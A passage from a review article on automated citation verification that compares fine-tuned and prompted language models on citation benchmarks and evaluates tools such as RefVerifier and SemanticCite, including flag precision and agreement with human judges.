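| Qwen 7B, trained | 89.9 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 87.4 |
| Llama 8B, trained | 78.8 | 67.3 | 84.2 | 76.8 |
| T5, trained | 83.6 | 73.2 | 83.9 | 80.2 |
| SciBERT, trained | 72.5 | 59.3 | 89.2 | 73.7 |

Before training, the small Qwen model answered "support" for 87% of the claims, apparently whenever the claim and the abstract shared a topic. It labeled a claim about vitamin B12 as supported by an abstract that never mentions the vitamin. After training, it had the highest score of any model, but its lead over Qwen-Max came entirely from the neutral label. Both large prompted models in the table did better than the trained model on contradictions.

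The trained models' neutral scores are suspiciously high, because recognising that a text doesn't settle a claim should take at least as careful a reading as recognising that it contradicts one. Yet SciBERT beat every prompted model on the neutral label while doing badly on contradictions. The pattern is even starker in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026). Two models trained on 1,008 SciFact examples scored 100 on the neutral label, but only 76 and 73 on refuted claims. GPT-4o, without this training, scored 82 on neutral claims and 88 on refuted ones.

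A perfect score on the label that prompted models do worst on suggests that these pairs can be identified by something other than their meaning. The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "structural dataset shortcuts". Its best trained model, Mistral-7B, had a macro-F1 of 88.4 against 85.6 for GPT-4o, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). The gap was larger on HealthVer, a set of health claims, where Mistral-7B scored 65.2 and GPT-4o scored 53.2.

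### The 222 real citations

Scores on NealSmith are far lower. The table shows the results when Huang and colleagues gave the models some of the body of the reference as well as the abstract.

| Model | Support | Contradict | Neutral | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, prompted | 80.1 | 19.3 | 14.8 | 38.1 |
| Qwen-Plus, prompted, with the best search | 76.9 | 24.3 | 28.7 | 43.3 |
| Qwen 7B, prompted | 82.8 | 0.0 | 30.8 | 37.9 |
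| Qwen 7B, trained | 85.7 | 23.7 | 42.6 | 50.7 |
| Llama 8B, trained | 82.9 | 14.0 | 37.8 | 44.9 |
| T5, trained | 85.7 | 5.0 | 53.4 | 47.4 |
| SciBERT, trained | 79.7 | 29.4 | 50.5 | 53.2 |

About three quarters of the citations in the full sample were sound. If the 222 citations have the same mix, a program that accepted every citation would have an F1 of about 86 on "support" and a macro-F1 of about 29. With abstracts alone, the four large prompted models had macro-F1 scores between 33 and 37, not far above that program's.

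On the NealSmith dataset, SciBERT scored higher than either fine-tuned large language model, with 50.4 against at most 48.1 from abstracts and 53.2 against 50.7 with more text. This contradicts Huang and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuned large language models outperform the other models on both datasets.

Training also did little to improve scores on "contradict", the label that matters most to an editor, which here covers all the unsupported citations. The trained Qwen model scored about the same on it as the best prompted model, and its advantage came from the other two labels. SciBERT scored highest on "contradict", but the dataset has only about 27 such citations, so its lead may amount to a couple of them.

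To rule out memorisation, Huang and colleagues compared the trained models' scores on the training and test portions, using abstracts. Macro-F1 was only five or six points lower on the test portion, which they consider reasonable. But Llama's score for "contradict" fell from 43 on the training portion to 23 on the test portion, so it had partly memorised the errors. Qwen scored 18 and 19, so it had not learned to recognise the errors even in the examples it trained on.

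### How the relabelling lowers the scores

The scores are low partly because Smith and Cumberledge's four labels were converted into SciFact's three. Unsubstantiated and partially substantiated citations both became "contradict", so a model that answers "neutral" when the reference doesn't mention the point is marked wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion was imprecise and may have affected the results.

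The neutral label also causes sensible answers to be marked wrong. It is reserved for statements that are impossible to substantiate, such as a vague claim to have used another paper's methods. But the cited paper may well describe those methods, so a model comparing the two texts could reasonably answer "support".

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the 222 citations have the mix that Times Higher Education reported for the full sample, 166 are sound, 29 are impossible to substantiate, 19 are unsubstantiated and 8 are partially substantiated. A checker might accept the sound citations and the 29 impossible ones, answer "neutral" when the reference lacks the point, and answer "contradict" when it finds a minor error. If the reference lacks the point for all 19 unsubstantiated citations, this checker would have a macro-F1 of 46, compared with 43 for the best prompted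 model.

The relabelling can't be the whole explanation, though, because it didn't change which citations count as sound. With abstracts and no examples, the large prompted models scored between 61 and 77 on "support", below the 86 that a model would get by accepting every citation. DeepSeek-V3 scored lowest and must have rejected about half of the sound citations. GPT-4o was similarly strict when Zhang and Abernethy gave it only abstracts.

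The merged labels may also exaggerate the benefit of training. A trained model can learn from examples that "neutral" now has an unusual meaning, whereas a prompted model lacks this information. If many of the impossible cases are sentences such as "we followed the methods of", a model could learn to spot them without using the reference. T5's scores of 53 on "neutral" and 5 on "contradict" fit this explanation. Retraining the models with the reference removed would be a simple test.

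Small trained models are good at classifying citing sentences. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) tests how well models identify why authors cite a paper, for example as background or for a method. Trained versions of SciBERT and a similar model, SPECTER, beat all eight prompted language models on both datasets and cost much less to run.

### A few examples in the prompt

Worked examples in the prompt can show a model what the labels mean without further training. Huang and colleagues tried three, one for each label. On NealSmith with abstracts, all four large models did worse with the examples, some slightly and some clearly. On SciFact with abstracts, only Qwen-Plus improved, from 75.5 to 79.2.

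DeepSeek-R1's score on SciFact fell from 80.7 to 46.0. A drop that large seems more likely to come from how the model handled the longer prompt than from an inability to compare two texts. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* also found that extra examples did not reliably help.

Three examples may be too few to explain the "contradict" category in NealSmith, which mixes different kinds of error. An example might show a wrong number when the next error the model has to detect is a citation of an irrelevant paper.

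### Three ways to add the full text

Huang and colleagues also tested three ways to add text from the body of the reference to the abstract. They used only NealSmith for this comparison because SciFact's labels depend on abstracts alone. The first method adds the ten sentences most similar to the abstract, the second adds the ten most similar to the statement, and the third includes the whole paper. The table shows macro-F1.

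| Model | Sentences similar to the abstract | Sentences similar to the statement | Whole paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, prompted | 38.1 | 38.1 | 35.1 |
| Qwen 7B, trained | 50.7 | 45.2 | Not tested |
| Llama 8B, trained | 44.9 | 42.2 | Not tested |

Qwen-Plus's F1 for errors fell from 19 to 11 when it was given the whole paper, while its score for sound citations rose slightly. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the same weakness on Citation-Integrity.

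The trained models did best with sentences similar to the abstract, and Huang and colleagues recommend this method. This is surprising, because such sentences mostly repeat the abstract. For the small Qwen model, the method's advantage comes almost entirely from the neutral label, where the model scored 43 with this method and 26 with the other. If the trained models recognise neutral cases partly from the wording of the statement, these results are of little use for judging which passages are useful evidence.

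It is also unclear whether the extra text helped. Compared with abstracts alone, it raised the trained Qwen model's macro-F1 by 3.2 points but lowered the Llama model's by the same amount.

A proper search did more for prompted models. Qwen-Plus scored 41.8 when it received passages chosen by a combination of keyword search and embeddings. It scored 43.3 with a method in which a language model first invents two passages, one supporting the statement and one refuting it. The system then searches the paper with the statement and with each invented passage, and keeps six results. Looking for a refutation makes sense because a search with the statement alone favours passages that appear to support it. The F1 for errors was 24 with this method and 17 with the combined search, but this is weak evidence because there were so few errors.

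### Mistakes that training did not remove

Huang and colleagues read the trained models' mistakes and describe four types, with an example of each from SciFact but no counts.

In one example, the claim is that people whose vitamin D level is above 75 nmol per litre don't need a high calcium intake to prevent a certain gland disorder. The model answered "support", but the gold label is neutral. According to Huang and colleagues, the model can misjudge such a claim when the abstract gives the level in a different unit.

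In another case the model confused the largest increase with the largest total. The claim is that Nigerian doctors are the largest group of doctors in the United States who trained in sub-Saharan Africa. The abstract reports only that their number grew the most, but the model again answered "support".

The third type of mistake is dropping a condition. A claim about growing heart cells names four substances that researchers must add, and the model overlooked them. The abstract supports the claim, but the model answered "neutral".

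The last example is less clearly a model error. The claim is that 1,000 people in the UK carry the infection behind variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease without symptoms. The abstract gives an infection rate but no population. The annotators treated the UK's approximate population as common knowledge, multiplied it by the rate and chose "contradict". The model answered "neutral", which would be correct under the rule, used by some tools, that the model must rely only on the reference.

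The confusions over units and totals are more worrying for an editor, because the model accepted claims that the abstract doesn't support. They also resemble the minor errors in real papers, such as the wrong percentage in the anatomy article.

### SemanticCite: small models trained on GPT-4.1's labels

Human labels are scarce, so Haan (2025) had GPT-4.1 produce the labels for *SemanticCite*. This is a complete citation-checking tool with models small enough that a university could run them on its own computers.

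The tool first reduces the citing sentence to its factual claim, removing phrases such as "Smith et al. found that". It splits the reference into pieces of 512 characters, then selects 15 pieces using embeddings and another 15 by keyword search. A reranking model picks the best three. The search covers the whole paper, but the model that gives the verdict receives only about 1,500 characters (roughly 250 words). This is less than half as much text as Zhang and Abernethy provided in their excerpts.

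The possible verdicts are "supported", "partially supported", "unsupported" and "uncertain". Haan collected 1,111 citations from eight fields, using a language model to select sentences with a single reference and a specific claim. GPT-4.1 labelled the citations, and Haan used QLoRA to train three sizes of Qwen3 on about 90% of them. The remaining 112 were the test set.

| Model | Same label as GPT-4.1 | Weighted score | Macro-F1 |
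|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 50.0% | 75.2% | 33.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.4% | 83.6% | 49.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.1% | 83.9% | 50.1 |

The weighted score gives partial credit for near misses. It puts the labels on a scale, with "supported" at 3, "partially supported" at 2, "unsupported" at 1 and "uncertain" at 0, and deducts a third of a point for each step between the model's answer and GPT-4.1's. This makes the results look better than they are. A program that always answered "partially supported" would score at least 67% on any test set without uncertain cases, because it would never be more than one step off. The score also deducts more for calling a supported citation "uncertain" than for calling it "unsupported", which few editors would agree with.

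The first column measures agreement with GPT-4.1, which can differ greatly from accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4.1 were right about 80% of the citations. A model that agreed with it on 66% could be right about anywhere from 46% to 86%, depending on whether it copied GPT-4.1's mistakes or avoided them. The small models were trained on GPT-4.1's labels, so the greater risk is that they copied its mistakes.

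GPT-4.1 also based its labels on excerpts found by the same kind of search, not on whole papers. If the search missed the supporting passage, GPT-4.1 may have labeled the citation unsupported, and a small model that did the same would be scored as correct. The test therefore can't detect failures of the search, although Haan presents the retrieval design as one of the tool's main strengths.

Haan acknowledges the reliance on GPT-4.1 and recommends adding human labels. But the results don't establish the abstract's claim that the trained models perform comparably to large commercial systems, since the only commercial model involved supplied the answers. According to Haan, the untrained Qwen3 models were much less accurate and consistently failed to follow the required output format. The paper gives no figures for them, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from better judgement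 and how much from learning the format.

### LAGMiD: adding the citation network

Wu and colleagues combined training with information about which papers cite which. Their system, LAGMiD, reached an F1 of 92 out of 100 on 50 of Zhang and Abernethy's pairs.

In LAGMiD, a language model checks the statement against the reference, then against the most relevant papers that the reference cites, judging at each step whether the finding has stayed the same. Doing this for every citation would be slow, so Wu and colleagues trained a graph neural network, a small model that works on the links between papers, to imitate the language model's reasoning. The finished system runs about ten times faster than a single direct check by the language model.

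Following the chain of citations by itself raised Qwen3-8B's F1 on the 50 pairs only from 81 to 83, a difference of perhaps one citation. Most of the gain came with the trained network. On two-label versions of the other datasets, LAGMiD scored 82 against Qwen's 72 on SciFact, and 83 against Qwen's 77 on a set of computer science papers.

Wu and colleagues created the errors in the computer science set by inserting references to collaborators' papers, other articles in the same journal and papers in unrelated fields. The citation network could help detect such references, and also the manipulated citations that probably make up much of Zhang and Abernethy's set. It is much less likely to help detect a wrong percentage, because the link between the two papers looks the same whether the number is right or wrong.

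### Where instructions are enough

Models seem to learn largely the conventions of one group of annotators from training. One SciFact claim is that raising the level of a protein called dynein in fruit fly neurons makes more microtubules (tiny structural fibres) grow towards the cell body. The abstract describes only what happens without dynein, when some of the fibres point the wrong way. A prompted model labelled the claim "neutral", while the trained model gave the gold label, "contradict".

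Huang and colleagues analysed which words influenced each answer and concluded that the trained model had identified the key difference in meaning. But the abstract reports no experiment that raised dynein levels. The annotators evidently inferred that if removing the protein causes the disorder, adding more wouldn't. That is reasonable, but "neutral" is defensible too, and the trained model had an advantage because it had been trained on examples of how SciFact's annotators treat such cases.

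A model that has learned a convention is useful to a journal with its own rules and enough labelled examples, but it can be useless elsewhere. When Zhang and Abernethy tried SciFact models on general citations, the models answered "not enough information" every time.

Prompting a strong model is enough to detect a reference that contradicts the statement or is unrelated to it, provided the model sees the right passage. Prompted models beat the trained ones on SciFact's contradictions. None of the models that Liu and colleagues tested on VeriCite was trained for the task, yet all did well on unsupported claims and wrong numbers. Even the small Qwen3-8B did better with a prompt than a trained SciBERT on all three of Wu and colleagues' datasets. SciBERT led on NealSmith, but Wu and colleagues' results strengthen the suspicion that its lead there had more to do with the labels than with reading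 the references.

Prompting is not yet enough to detect overstated or partly supported claims, but there is little evidence that training would solve the problem. On Citation-Integrity, a trained model caught far more of the inaccurate citations than GPT-4 did. On He and colleagues' corpus, small trained models and large prompted models had the same average score when the search worked well.

Using a larger model is another option. In VeriCite, when both models reasoned before answering, macro-F1 over the ten labels was 47 for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and 60 for one with 397 billion. The larger model scored slightly higher than GPT-6.1-sol. Its weights are public, so a publisher with enough hardware could run it without sending confidential manuscripts to an outside company. Training a model on these errors would first require more examples than VeriCite has.

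## Trials on complete manuscripts

In most published tests, the checker receives a statement already matched with its reference, but a peer reviewer has only the manuscript. A tool for reviewers must find the citations, obtain the cited papers and locate the evidence before it can judge whether that evidence supports the statement, and it can fail at any of these steps. Mocan and colleagues built RefVerifier to do all of this, measured most of the steps separately, and then tried the tool on eight manuscripts.

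### Losses along the way

RefVerifier finds citations by searching the text for markers such as "[12]" or, in a LaTeX file, for citation commands. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra then identifies the words each citation covers. It also sorts the statements into seven types, such as causal, comparative and statistical, because the instructions for the verdict differ by type. Next, the tool compares each entry in the reference list with three catalogues and marks it as validated, impossible to validate or suspicious. It then looks for the papers themselves, starting with stored copies and PDFs that the reviewer has uploaded and searching Google Scholar only if everything else fails.

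| Step | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the sentences with citations in clean text | 1,703 sentences | All 578 found, plus 12 false finds |
| Find the citations in a PDF | 10 preprints | 93% found |
| Match each citation with its part of the text | 8 manuscripts | 86% right |
| Obtain the full text | 992 references | 57.6% obtained |
| Obtain the right paper | Downloaded PDFs | 93% right |
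| Locate the annotators' evidence in the full text | 65 biomedical citations | 68% located |
| Give the right verdict from gold evidence | 100 biomedical citations | 73% right |
| Give the right verdict from three retrieved passages | The same 100 | 64% right |

These results come from different material, so multiplying them gives only a rough estimate of the total loss. For 100 references like those in the retrieval test, the tool would obtain about 58 PDFs, of which 54 would be the right paper, and reach the right verdict on about 34. For 100 references in biomedicine, it would reach the right verdict on about 21. Most of the loss comes from papers the tool can't get, which a better language model would not fix.

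### References out of reach

The chance of getting a paper depends mostly on its field and age. RefVerifier obtained 86% of the references in computer science and in physics, 52% in mathematics and 35% in biomedicine. It obtained 90% of the references published between 2020 and 2022 but only 45% of those from before 2015. It also obtained 93% of the references with a DOI or preprint number and 45% of those without. Its overall rate of 57.6% reflects a sample in which nearly half of the references were biomedical. DeepSciVerify obtained 81%, but from an easier sample of well-cited papers.

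Better software would help only a little. Of the 421 references that the tool failed to obtain, 231 had no free copy, 77 had no identifier to search with, and 113 had a free copy that the tool missed. If it had found all 113, its overall retrieval rate would have risen to 69%. Mocan and colleagues had already raised the rate for biomedical references from 21% to 35% by adding two more open archives.

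An incomplete copy of a cited paper can be worse than no copy. Reviewers who tried the tool noticed that for some paywalled papers it had downloaded only the publisher's free preview of the first few pages. It then returned "not supported" when it should have warned that the rest of the paper was missing.

When the system in *BIBAGENT* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) can't get a paywalled reference, it collects freely available papers that cite the same work and infers its contents from them. This should help with a well-known finding that everyone reports correctly, but it is risky for the errors that matter most, because authors copy citations from one another. Mocan and colleagues describe an unsupported claim about muscle damage that spread through a network of 242 papers, and a vote among those papers would probably have confirmed it. In VeriCite's focus-group example, about half of the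 205 citing articles had misread the source, so a vote would have been close to a tie.

Li and colleagues report that their system detects 100% of miscitations when it can read the reference. Their benchmark has 6,350 cases from 254 fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the cases, and another model and human experts checked them. They used only source papers about which a panel of models had failed all ten test questions, so the models could not rely on memory. But every case is a miscitation, so the result doesn't show how many sound citations the system would flag, and a program that flagged everything would also detect 100%. Two of the five error categories also include faults that a database could catch, such as retracted papers and references that nobody can trace.

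### From the full text to a verdict

Once RefVerifier has the paper, it must find the right passage. Mocan and colleagues counted a search as successful if the annotators' evidence was among the top three passages. The tool succeeded 98% of the time on SciFact's abstracts, where it had only a few sentences to choose from, and 68% of the time on full papers from Citation-Integrity.

Much of the difficulty was in ranking passages. An embedding search put the right passage in its top ten for 75% of the full-paper citations, but in its top three for only 52%. A strong reranking model raised the top-three figure to 69%. The tool's current default, in which gpt-5.6-terra reads the whole paper in one call, reached 68%, one citation fewer out of 65. On full papers, the new default therefore did about as well as the old approach, although Mocan and colleagues describe it as better. Its real advantage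 is that it is simpler. Some of the misses may not matter, because the students who labelled Citation-Integrity often disagreed about which sentences were evidence.

Mocan and colleagues measured how much imperfect search worsens models' results by giving several models the same 100 citations twice, once with the annotators' passages and once with the three passages the tool found. They counted "partially supported" as "supported".

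| Model | Reasoning effort | Accuracy, gold evidence | Accuracy, three retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | High | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Medium | 62% | 52% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Not adjustable | 64% | 47% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | Low | 72% | 59% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | Medium | 73% | 64% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | High | 72% | 62% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about nine points, but all the models did worse with retrieved passages, so the loss is real. The differences between effort levels are too small to mean anything. A bigger concern is that a program that passed every citation would also have scored 64%, if the 100 citations have the same mix of supported and unsupported ones as the whole corpus. The tool may still be more useful, since it flags some real errors, but accuracy alone doesn't measure that.

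The verdicts of gpt-5.6-terra with gold evidence varied widely across four datasets. In the table, the lenient score counts "partially supported" as "supported", and the strict score counts it as "not enough information".

| Dataset | Accuracy, lenient | Accuracy, strict | Macro-F1, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 91% | 65% | 0.89 |
| SCitance | 78% | 60% | 0.80 |
| Citation-Integrity | 72% | 32% | 0.62 |
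| SciCiteVal | 66% | 39% | 0.43 |

Mocan and colleagues attribute the spread in scores to how the datasets were made. SciFact has clean, human-written contradictions, and the researchers believe that obvious negations inflate the SCitance score. SciCiteVal has no cases of "not enough information", so macro-F1 on that dataset can't exceed 0.67 if the missing label counts as zero.

Only "partially supported" verdicts can cause a gap between the two accuracy columns. The lenient score counts such a verdict as correct when the citation is sound, and the strict score counts it as correct when the right answer is "not enough information". On Citation-Integrity the gap is 40 points, so the tool called at least 40 of the 100 citations "partially supported" when they were sound. With about 64 sound citations in the sample, that would be well over half of them. The tool had the annotators' own evidence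 in this test, so bad search can't explain this.

### Eight manuscripts

To test the whole tool, one person annotated 145 statement-reference pairs from eight manuscripts. The tool's verdict matched the annotator's on 71% of the pairs, with all four labels kept separate. Most of the disagreements were the cautious verdicts already mentioned, where the tool labelled 25 of the 118 claims "partially supported".

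The annotator chose the verdicts without seeing the tool's, but identified the statements and evidence passages by correcting the tool's suggestions. People tend to accept reasonable suggestions, which probably raised the tool's scores for those steps. For example, the tool found 91% of the annotator's evidence, much more than on Citation-Integrity, where the annotators had never seen its output. The annotator chose only 53% of the passages the tool returned, though Mocan and colleagues think many of the others were also relevant.

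Mocan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the claims were well supported, so it is hard to tell from this test how well RefVerifier finds errors. If the 118 claims are all those that the annotator considered supported, a program that answered "supported" every time would have scored 81%, ten percentage points more than RefVerifier. The test is better evidence about false alarms. A reviewer who followed up every "partially supported" verdict would have checked at least 21% of the sound citations unnecessarily.

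### Speed, and what reviewers thought

A typical run took about 11 minutes, for a manuscript with around 39 references and 60 claims. Most of that time was spent finding and downloading papers. The language model took at most 6.3 minutes in total in any run. Smith and Cumberledge took two months to check 250 citations by hand, so speed is not an obstacle, although a person still has to read the results.

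Eleven experienced reviewers tried RefVerifier on a manuscript, ten of them in their own field, and rated it on a seven-point scale. They found it useful and easy to learn, with a median of 6 for both. The median was also 6 for its ability to find evidence and for its verdicts, but no reviewer strongly agreed that either was correct. Most would check a "supported" verdict themselves before accepting it, and they were even more determined to check a "not supported" one.

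If reviewers recheck both kinds of verdict, the tool finds the passage for them, but they still have to judge whether it supports the statement. That could still save a lot of time, since finding one sentence in a long paper is the tedious part. The survey can't show whether reviewers would catch more errors with the tool, because it recorded opinions, and nobody compared reviewers with and without the tool.

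Their complaints fit the measurements. Several said that the tool labelled claims "partially supported" because of small differences in terminology, and one would have changed about a third of those verdicts to "supported". Some extracted claims included an unrelated sentence from just before the citation. The tool sometimes checked the items of a list one by one when the source supported the list as a whole. Some explanations relied on parts of the manuscript outside the claim.

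### How many flags are right

The usefulness of a flag depends heavily on how common errors are. Suppose a checker catches 85% of faulty citations and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. These figures are illustrative but plausible. GPT-4 Turbo caught 84% of Zhang and Abernethy's unsubstantiated pairs when given excerpts, and RefVerifier's false alarms came to at least 21% on the eight manuscripts.

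If *p* is the share of citations that are faulty, the share of flags that are right is

precision = 0.85*p* / (0.85*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*))

In Zhang and Abernethy's test set, 112 of the 250 pairs are unsubstantiated. The checker would catch about 95 of them and wrongly flag about 28 of the other 138, so about 77% of its flags would be right. In Smith and Cumberledge's random sample, about 12% of citations were unsubstantiated or partially substantiated. At that rate, 1,000 citations would include 120 faulty ones. The checker would catch 102 of them and wrongly flag 176 others, so about 37% of its flags would be right. For medicine, Baethge and Jergas put the rate of major errors at 8.0%.

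| Citations checked | Faulty | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Abernethy's 250 pairs | 112 | 95 | 28 | 77% |
| 1,000 citations, 12% faulty | 120 | 102 | 176 | 37% |
| 1,000 citations, 8% faulty | 80 | 68 | 184 | 27% |

The checker is equally good in all three rows, but in the last row nearly three out of four flags are false. Across the confidence interval for the rate of major errors, 6.4% to 10.0%, the share of correct flags ranges only from about 23% to 32%. Individual journals or fields could differ far more. Baethge and Jergas estimate that a new study might find a rate of major errors anywhere from 2% to 26%, and over that range the share of correct flags would run from 8% to 60%. For an editor who also wants to know about minor errors and second-hand citations, the total error rate of 16.9% gives a share of 46%. This assumes that the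 checker catches those errors equally well, which it probably doesn't, since subtle errors are the ones models miss. The same arithmetic is a reason not to treat the 981 flags in the audit of 2,898 biomedical citations as 981 errors.

To raise the share of flags that are correct, developers should concentrate on reducing false alarms. If 8% of citations are wrong, a checker that caught every error but still flagged 20% of sound citations would be correct in only 30% of its flags. If it still caught 85% of errors but flagged only 10% of sound citations, 43% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct at that detection rate, it could flag no more than about 7% of sound citations.

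A checker with 27% precision can still save a lot of work. In the last row of the table, it flags 252 of the 1,000 citations, and those contain 85% of the errors. A reviewer who reads only the flagged citations finds an error in about one in four, compared with one in twelve or thirteen when picking at random. Fewer than 2% of the citations that the checker passes are faulty. For a manuscript with 60 claims, the reviewer would have about 15 flags to check, of which four would be real errors.

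That assumes the checker can read every reference. If it obtains only 57.6% of them, and errors are equally common in the rest, it catches 49% of the errors in the manuscript instead of 85%. If it obtains only 35%, the biomedical rate, it catches 30%.

### Errors planted in recent preprints

When a manuscript contains few errors, researchers can add some and see whether a tool finds them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* does this with 30 preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all newer than the training data of the models involved. A language model inserted several kinds of errors into each preprint, including 45 citation errors per field. A third of the citation errors were subtle, such as a quoted value shifted by about its own margin of error. Another third were clearer, such as crediting a paper with a method it didn't use, and the rest reversed the cited conclusion.

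Skepthical, one of the systems tested, always downloads the cited papers and checks statements against them. The others could in principle notice a bad citation from their general knowledge. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also had access to the preprint server. The table shows the share of planted citation errors that each system found, with margins of error of about 9 to 14 percentage points.

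| System | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence instruction | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 20.9% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18.2% | 57.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 26.7% | 60.0% |
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 53.3% |

Reading the cited papers made a large difference in astrophysics. Claude Code could have downloaded them too but never did, so a tool with access to the literature may not use it. In machine learning, Skepthical had no advantage. More of the errors there (14 of 45, against 4 of 45 in astrophysics) were ones that anyone familiar with the field might notice, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper. The models also seem to have learned the machine learning literature better, since they found more of the errors that should have required reading the cited paper.

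Even the best system missed about half of the planted citation errors in astrophysics and 40% in machine learning. Skepthical checks only the statements it picks out as important, which may explain some of its misses. The detailed instructions, which tell the model to look at citations among other things, mattered a great deal in machine learning. A reviewer who simply asks a chatbot for a referee report should not expect it to check the references.

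On copies without planted errors, only 2.8% of Skepthical's flags in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning were clearly false. This doesn't contradict the calculation for the illustrative checker, because the percentages cover flags of every kind, including unclear writing and inconsistent results, and real preprints have many such problems. Doubtful flags also did not count as false. No separate rate for citation flags comes from a large enough sample to use in a calculation like the one for medicine.

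Nguyen and Bagci (2026) ran a much smaller test of the citation checker in ScientistCrew, a team of AI agents that writes papers. The checker is an agent that compares each sentence containing a citation with the abstract of the cited paper. Nguyen and Bagci redirected five citations to the wrong papers, left six unchanged, and ran the checker three times. Each time, it flagged all five redirected citations and none of the unchanged ones.

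The swaps were less obvious than the codon article. In one, a sentence about robust loss functions cited a paper on loss correction, a different way of training a model on data with wrong labels. But the checker's perfect score came from only five errors and six sound citations, so its true detection rate could be as low as 55% and its true false-alarm rate could be nearly 40%. Repeating the run three times shows that the checker is consistent but adds no new cases.

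Nguyen and Bagci also had two people audit five finished papers written by AI systems. Among 82 sentences with citations, the auditors found one whose reference supported it only in part. If machine-written papers in general had such a low error rate, about 19 out of 20 flags from the illustrative checker would be false. The sample is far too small to establish that rate in general, and the papers were short reports on narrow subjects.

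### What the reviewer still has to do

A reviewer has to open the evidence for every flag, because most flags may be false. The reviewer mainly needs to know whether the rest of the cited paper supports the statement, and the displayed passage may not settle that. For "partially supported" flags, the reviewer also has to decide whether the missing detail matters, which requires knowledge of the field. For example, a chemist can tell whether it matters that a sentence about copper cites a source on palladium.

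References that the tool couldn't obtain, or at least those that the argument depends on, need checking by hand. A reviewer with access to a university library can often download the paywalled papers and upload them to RefVerifier. Nguyen and Bagci likewise tell ScientistCrew's users to check citations that couldn't be judged from an abstract. Users would also do well to check that the tool compared the right words with the right paper, since RefVerifier matched 14% of citations with the wrong part of the text, and 7% of its downloads were the wrong paper.

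RefVerifier's label "validated" means only that the catalogues list the reference. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, warns that the same is true of verified citations in AI search tools.

None of these tools look for statements that should have a citation but lack one, because they start from the citations in the manuscript. Baethge and Jergas note that none of the studies they pooled measured this fault either.

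Mocan and colleagues think publishers are better placed than individual researchers to negotiate the right to process paywalled papers. Publishers could also pay for the models and make sure that the companies providing them don't keep unpublished manuscripts. Mocan and colleagues plan a live trial with a journal, conference or other partner, which would be the first chance to see whether reviewers come to rely too much on the tool.

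## Agreement with human judges on sources cited by AI systems

Chatbots and AI search tools now cite sources in their answers, and researchers who study these citations mostly use a language model, called the *judge*, to check them. The judge reads a statement and a source and decides whether the source supports the statement, much like a model that checks scholarly citations. Although the statements come from AI systems and the sources are often web pages, researchers have compared judges with people on far more pairs of statements and sources in this setting than in any study of scientific papers.

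### Doctors as the yardstick

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a program that checks the sources chatbots give for medical answers. The program splits each answer into statements, and a judge compares each statement with the sources in the same answer. The published study covers seven chatbots, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

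Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), by four of the same authors, describes an early version of this work. A statement counted as supported if at least one source in the answer supported it. A journal needs a stricter rule, because a wrong citation passes this test whenever another source in the answer contains the claim. In one case, a chatbot recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, but its source covered only biphasic ones, which use lower currents. A judge could easily miss this mismatch, since the topic and most of the terms are the same.

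Physicians reviewed hundreds of pairs of statements and cited sources to test the judge, which was GPT-4 in the early version. GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another, and the paper describes the method as surprisingly reliable.

That comparison favors the model, because a consensus contains fewer mistakes than one doctor's verdicts. Suppose three doctors each judge 90% of pairs correctly, with two possible verdicts and independent mistakes. Any two of them agree on 82% of pairs, but their majority is right on 97%. A fourth, equally accurate doctor would agree with the majority on 88% of pairs. A model that was right on only 85% would agree with the majority on 83%, which is higher than the agreement between two doctors even though the model is less accurate than each of them. Comparing each doctor with a consensus of the others would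 be fairer.

### GPT-4o and the assessors at TREC

The largest comparison comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation supported by the US standards agency NIST. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained NIST assessors on 10,907 pairs, each made up of a sentence and a passage it cited. The sentences came from answers that 45 systems had written to 36 questions. The passages came from web pages and were typically 500 to 1,000 characters long. A sentence could cite up to 20 passages, but there was only enough budget to assess the first.

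The labels were full support, partial support and no support. GPT-4o saw the sentence and the passage and returned a label without an explanation. For 22 of the questions, the assessors labelled the pairs without seeing GPT-4o's label. The table shows how the 6,742 pairs for those questions were distributed. Some cells were calculated from the published totals.

| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full |
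|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| Partial | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
| Full | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% |

GPT-4o and the assessors chose the same label for 56% of pairs. They would have agreed on about 34% by chance, so kappa is about 0.33, close to the 0.31 between students who labelled biomedical citations. GPT-4o and the assessors chose opposite labels, full support and no support, for only 7% of pairs. The other disagreements, over 80% of the total, involved the middle label.

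GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors, choosing a higher label than they did for 31% of pairs and a lower one for 13%. It gave "no support" to only 39% of the pairs that the assessors considered unsupported, but it rated 83% of them below full support. An editor who checked every citation that GPT-4o rated below full support would catch most of the bad ones but would also recheck a quarter of the good ones.

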